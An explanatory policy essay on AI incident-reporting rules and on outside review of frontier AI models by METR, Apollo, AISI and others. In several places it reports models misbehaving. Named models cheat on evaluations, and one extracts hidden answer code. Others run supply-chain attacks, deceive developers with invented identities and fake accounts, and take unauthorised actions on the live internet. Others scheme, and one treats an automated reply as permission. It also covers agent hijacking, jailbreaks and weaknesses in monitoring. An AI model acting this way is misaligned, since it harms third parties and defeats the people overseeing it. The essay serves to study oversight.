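| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

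The Californian definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This covers at least some near misses, which are often the least harmful warnings a company will get. The European code covers more kinds of harm and calls for follow-up reports.

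In both places, the deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so they do nothing about the 95% of failures that nobody reports. A company that monitors its model carefully will have to report more incidents than one that doesn't. The rules also treat each incident separately, so if Lathe adds 200 small security holes a day to the world's software, no single hole is likely to be serious enough to report.

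### The comparison with medicines

Medicines have a much longer record of staged testing and correction. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017, *Journal of the American Medical Association*) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 71 of them (32%) had at least one new safety problem serious enough for the agency to act. Three products were withdrawn, and the agency added 61 of its most prominent warnings and issued 59 other safety announcements. For the typical affected product, the first problem came to light 4.2 years after approval.

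Those products had all been through trials on human volunteers and review by an independent regulator. AI models usually get neither, so developers' tests before release probably miss at least as much. But the 32% is not a rate of mistaken approvals, because doctors kept prescribing nearly all of these drugs, with better instructions, and many of the approvals would still have been right if the regulator had known everything at the start.

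Downing and colleagues also found about 1.9 times as many safety problems among products approved close to the regulator's deadline. This fits the worry that deadlines lead to worse decisions, but products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, so the finding does not show that speed itself is dangerous. Perhaps the easy cases were approved quickly and the doubtful ones took until the deadline.

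The comparison with drugs is limited in several ways. A pill sold in 2010 contained the same substance as one sold in 2005, but a developer may change a model every few weeks, and its customers keep giving it new tools. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, who can report the harm to a doctor, while the victim of a break-in may never learn that an AI model was involved. Attackers also study a model's safeguards and look for ways around them, a problem that drug regulators don't face with side effects.

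The largest difference between drugs and AI models is how long they stay in use. A drug is usually on the market long enough that a problem is still worth finding even if it takes four years to appear. Anthropic released a successor to Claude Mythos Preview after two months. If a current model causes harm slowly, its developer may have retired it before the first good evidence arrives, and will then have to work out whether its replacements cause the same harm. If the model's weights are open, other people will still be running it on their own computers.

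## Review by outsiders

AI developers usually judge their own evidence, whereas a drug company has to persuade a regulator before it can sell a medicine. External reviewers, who examine a developer's models or safety claims from outside the company, may notice mistakes that its staff miss, because they start from different assumptions and have less to lose if a launch is delayed. When reviewers publish their findings, customers and governments can compare them with the developer's claims, which also gives the developer a reason to be careful.

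A reviewer can lack any of these advantages. For example, a reviewer that hopes to be invited back has a reason to please the company, and one that only reruns the company's own tests may add almost nothing.

### How much a second opinion is worth

Suppose that Lathe has a serious flaw, and that each of two reviewers would miss it 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). More generally,

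P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the chance that one reviewer misses the flaw and r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 19.5% of the time, more than twice as often. With a correlation of 1, they always make the same mistakes, and the second reviewer is useless.

Shared tests and data can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' errors. Suppose both reviewers rely on the same benchmark for half of all possible flaws, so they either both find each of those flaws or both miss it, and they work independently on the other half. If each reviewer misses 30% of the flaws in each half, the two together will miss 19.5% of all flaws. Adding ten more reviewers who use the same benchmark in the same way would only reduce this to about 15%, because none of them would catch the flaws that the benchmark misses.

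A second reviewer who uses different methods from the first can be more useful than a stronger one who uses the same methods. If the first reviewer has a 30% chance of missing Lathe's flaw, adding a second who misses half of all flaws, independently of the first, would reduce the chance that both miss it to 15%.

Two reviewers can also estimate how many flaws they have both missed, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in Lathe, the other finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the flaws that the first found. If she has also found about half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The two have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. But if they had used the same tools, they might have had 14 flaws in common. The calculation would then give a total of about 21, which is how many they had found between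 them, and the company would wrongly conclude that almost none were left.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms, and would block many good releases if each had a veto. But at present, the company can read an objection and release the system anyway.

### What reviewers can see, publish and stop

Outsiders can test a finished model, check the developer's written argument about risk, or work inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done all three.

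| | Testing a finished model | Checking a risk report | Working inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The model, sometimes without its safeguards, and some written answers | An unredacted report, internal documents and answers from staff | Internal tools, records and some or all staff |
| Time | Days or weeks | Results one to three months after the report | Six weeks to four months in some of OpenAI's agreements |
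| Power to publish | Often subject to the company's approval | The reviewer publishes, but the company can ask for redactions | From approval in advance to no veto, depending on the contract |
| Power over the release | None | None | None |

The largest difference from medicines is in the last row. An outside reviewer can advise a company against a release, and perhaps embarrass it, but cannot stop the release.

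### Testing a finished model

Outside testers often have little time. METR complained about this in April 2025, when it tested OpenAI's o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Better access doesn't always produce a clear answer. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without its usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, but Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the answer.

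METR calculated a time horizon for Sol of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. It did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based partly on the general trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. METR was probably right to use all the evidence it had, but an outside review that relies on the developer's scores will share any errors in them.

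OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

OpenAI reports that in the summer of 2025, it and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. They relaxed some safeguards for the tests and published the results on 27 August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall. It saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when people tried to misuse them, and some sycophancy in both companies' models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models usually obeyed the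 right instruction when instructions conflicted, but were less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Claude did especially well on some tests of scheming and especially badly on others.

Anthropic's favourable verdict on o3 is fairly credible, because a company gains when a rival's model looks bad. The exchange also subjected each model to tests that its own developer had not written. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's argument that no single team can explore every useful way to test a model. But no release depended on the results, because all the models were already public. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, but it had launched that model before the results came out, so it is hard to tell whether the exchange contributed to them.

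The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, using a simulation with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (corrupting software that other people's systems rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

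Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Astra carried out the most attacks of the three, but a developer that counted requests for permission might have thought it was the most cautious.

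AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI also found information from earlier incidents useful for assessing models. But it acknowledged that testers need to find failures no earlier model has shown, and that nobody yet knows how to do this well.

AISI published these results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's system card had included some of AISI's other results, but many customers were deciding how much to trust the model during those weeks, and they had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

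Outside experts can also underestimate a model. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had given the models more access at the start than it intended, so the test was easier than the one it had made its prediction about. Still, AISI had expected the test to last much longer, and it underestimated the models, as forecasters had with the Mathematical Olympiad.

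Testing can itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Giving more testers access to unguarded models creates more opportunities for such accidents.

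### Checking a developer's risk report

A reviewer can examine the developer's reasoning, with or without examining the model. This can expose mistakes that no test of the model would reveal. In Lathe's safety case, for example, two safeguards had a hidden dependence on the same detection software.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. METR says that for the first review, Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let it interview key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence it has received since then, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of a report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

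In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR found the conclusion inadequately supported and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Someone at Anthropic might have noticed the same gap, but readers of the report would probably not have heard about it.

These reviews can take months. METR published its review of the February report in May, and reviewed two sections of the August report in late October and early November. Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview after only two months. A careful review may therefore improve the company's reasoning about its next model without affecting the release of the current one.

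METR has also tried reviewing models separately from their release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which of its secrets METR could include in the public version. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically. Periodic review suits internal deployment particularly well, because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

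### Working inside the company

Some dangers are hard to judge from a finished model. METR found it mildly reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported it. If the next model seemed much better behaved, it might be more trustworthy or might have learned during training to hide its misbehaviour. To tell which, a reviewer would need to see how the company trained and monitored the model.

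In a pilot in the summer of 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Anthropic announced a much broader arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. CNA reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

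Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a good evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. Anthropic's lowest tier does not meet the last requirement. Anthropic said the evaluators in that tier were at an early stage, and that it might give SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

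Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced with four organisations on 16 November had much narrower terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
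| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will test the claims that training did not reward subversion, that hard tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is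 unfavourable.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. An engineer's warning could therefore lead Apollo to evidence, but the public might never hear of the warning if the evidence was missing or secret.

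The work with METR is smaller than METR wanted. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI admitting that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and notes that METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR does set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's than an auditor's. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. A follow-up planned for early 2027 would cover how OpenAI uses test results in its release decisions, making it the part of the four agreements most directly related to release.

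### Who chooses the reviewers

A company that hires its own reviewers can pick lenient ones and drop any that cause trouble. METR depends less on the companies it reviews for money than a commercial auditor does. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments. But it could not do most of this work if the companies stopped giving it access, so it has reason to worry about losing that access even when it is well funded.

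The same few organisations review several AI companies. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has tested many of OpenAI's models. If METR's methods have a blind spot, the whole industry may share it. Experienced evaluators are scarce, so companies can't easily avoid this overlap, but the risk is a good reason to pay for some evaluators that METR did not train or advise.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot choose or remove its examiners. Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, adds that large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their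 time trying to keep up with the company's documents.

Suppose Lathe's developer has 400 internal incident reports, five of which describe something serious, and the reviewers have time to read 40. If they choose at random, they have a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five. They can do better by searching for suspicious words or asking staff where to look. If the company chooses the 40, the reviewers may have no chance of seeing a serious one. A small team can still do useful work if it is free to search the reports and talk to staff, so limiting those conversations does more harm than it might seem to.

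The main complaint about OpenAI's agreements is that they give outside organisations too little access to its employees and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, accused it of quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

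OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. This may work well, but an employee with bad news about a manager is unlikely to report it through a process the company controls.

Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four organisations will check the most basic thing, which is whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find every test of a model sound without learning that management had overruled the people who ran the tests.

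### Trade secrets and redactions

Companies have reasons to limit what reviewers see and publish. Reviewers may later work for a competitor, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that this is why Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR by default. Anthropic will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's embedded team also keeps its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Reviewers can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information.

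Companies have also wanted more control over reviews than they seem to need to protect secrets. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who knew of the talks and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. By then, both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it normally redacts only confidential information.

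RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, also drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the outside report on the Hugging Face incident, and removed private data. The outside researchers said their main conclusions had not changed. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access, and protection for reviewers against retaliation.

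Outside review is hardest when essential evidence is secret. From August to October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had previously published an estimate of 1.7 times. Using Anthropic's own index, METR got 1.9 because its inside access let it include unreleased models.

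But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A year earlier, METR's redactions for OpenAI's GPT-5 had been minor, and Sato, answering for METR, said that none of them affected its conclusions. This time the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks.

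That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not to keep them from everyone else. A second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality agreement, or a government body, could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals.

### What is required and what is voluntary

American AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to have outside reviews. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a large developer to describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act does not require the developer to let evaluators test the model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

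The European Union's voluntary code of practice goes further. A company that signs it promises to have qualified independent evaluators test its most capable models, in addition to its own tests. The company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches early enough and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which requires such models to be tested but lets the company do the testing itself. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

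On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

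The accord also leaves most of the details to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a method of testing. The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Lathe's developer could pass such an audit with controls that worked as intended but were much too weak. Still, the accord has had some effect. OpenAI cited it as one reason for the November agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

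Government testing before release is voluntary as well. AISI describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as a voluntary collaboration, and OpenAI also calls its agreements with AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) voluntary. A company could withdraw from testing just before releasing its most worrying model.

### Whether outside findings change releases

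Outsiders have improved some products and tests. In July 2025, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two, and at first thought that attackers could not use them. Then it combined them with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI credits the US and UK government testers with helping it strengthen its safeguards. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so its findings led OpenAI to fix the product after release rather than delay it. METR also recommended changes to OpenAI's worst-case experiments on gpt-oss.

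The best example of an outside reviewer advising against a release is Apollo Research's test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic disclosed this when it released the finished model in May 2025, and said it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's warning may have made the released model safer, though Anthropic might have found and fixed the problem anyway. Because Apollo tested an unfinished version, the case doesn't show that a company would cancel a launch on a reviewer's advice.

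AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra are less encouraging. OpenAI released the model even though AISI had seen such attacks in its tests, and there is no public sign that the results delayed the release. Releasing it may still have been right, since OpenAI's normal filters are meant to block the attacks. Later in September, OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and cited its own tests.

METR's study of Anthropic may be a harder test. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not describe herself as one of the investigators, thinks the results show that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In early November, Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood. If the company disagrees with Cotra, most readers won't be able to tell who is right, because the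 evidence they would need is redacted.

Outsiders have affected a release most when a government acted on their findings, as happened after Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic compared Fable with other models only after the government's order. An independent body with access to several companies' models could have made that comparison before the order, perhaps in a day or two, and told the government how much danger Fable added.
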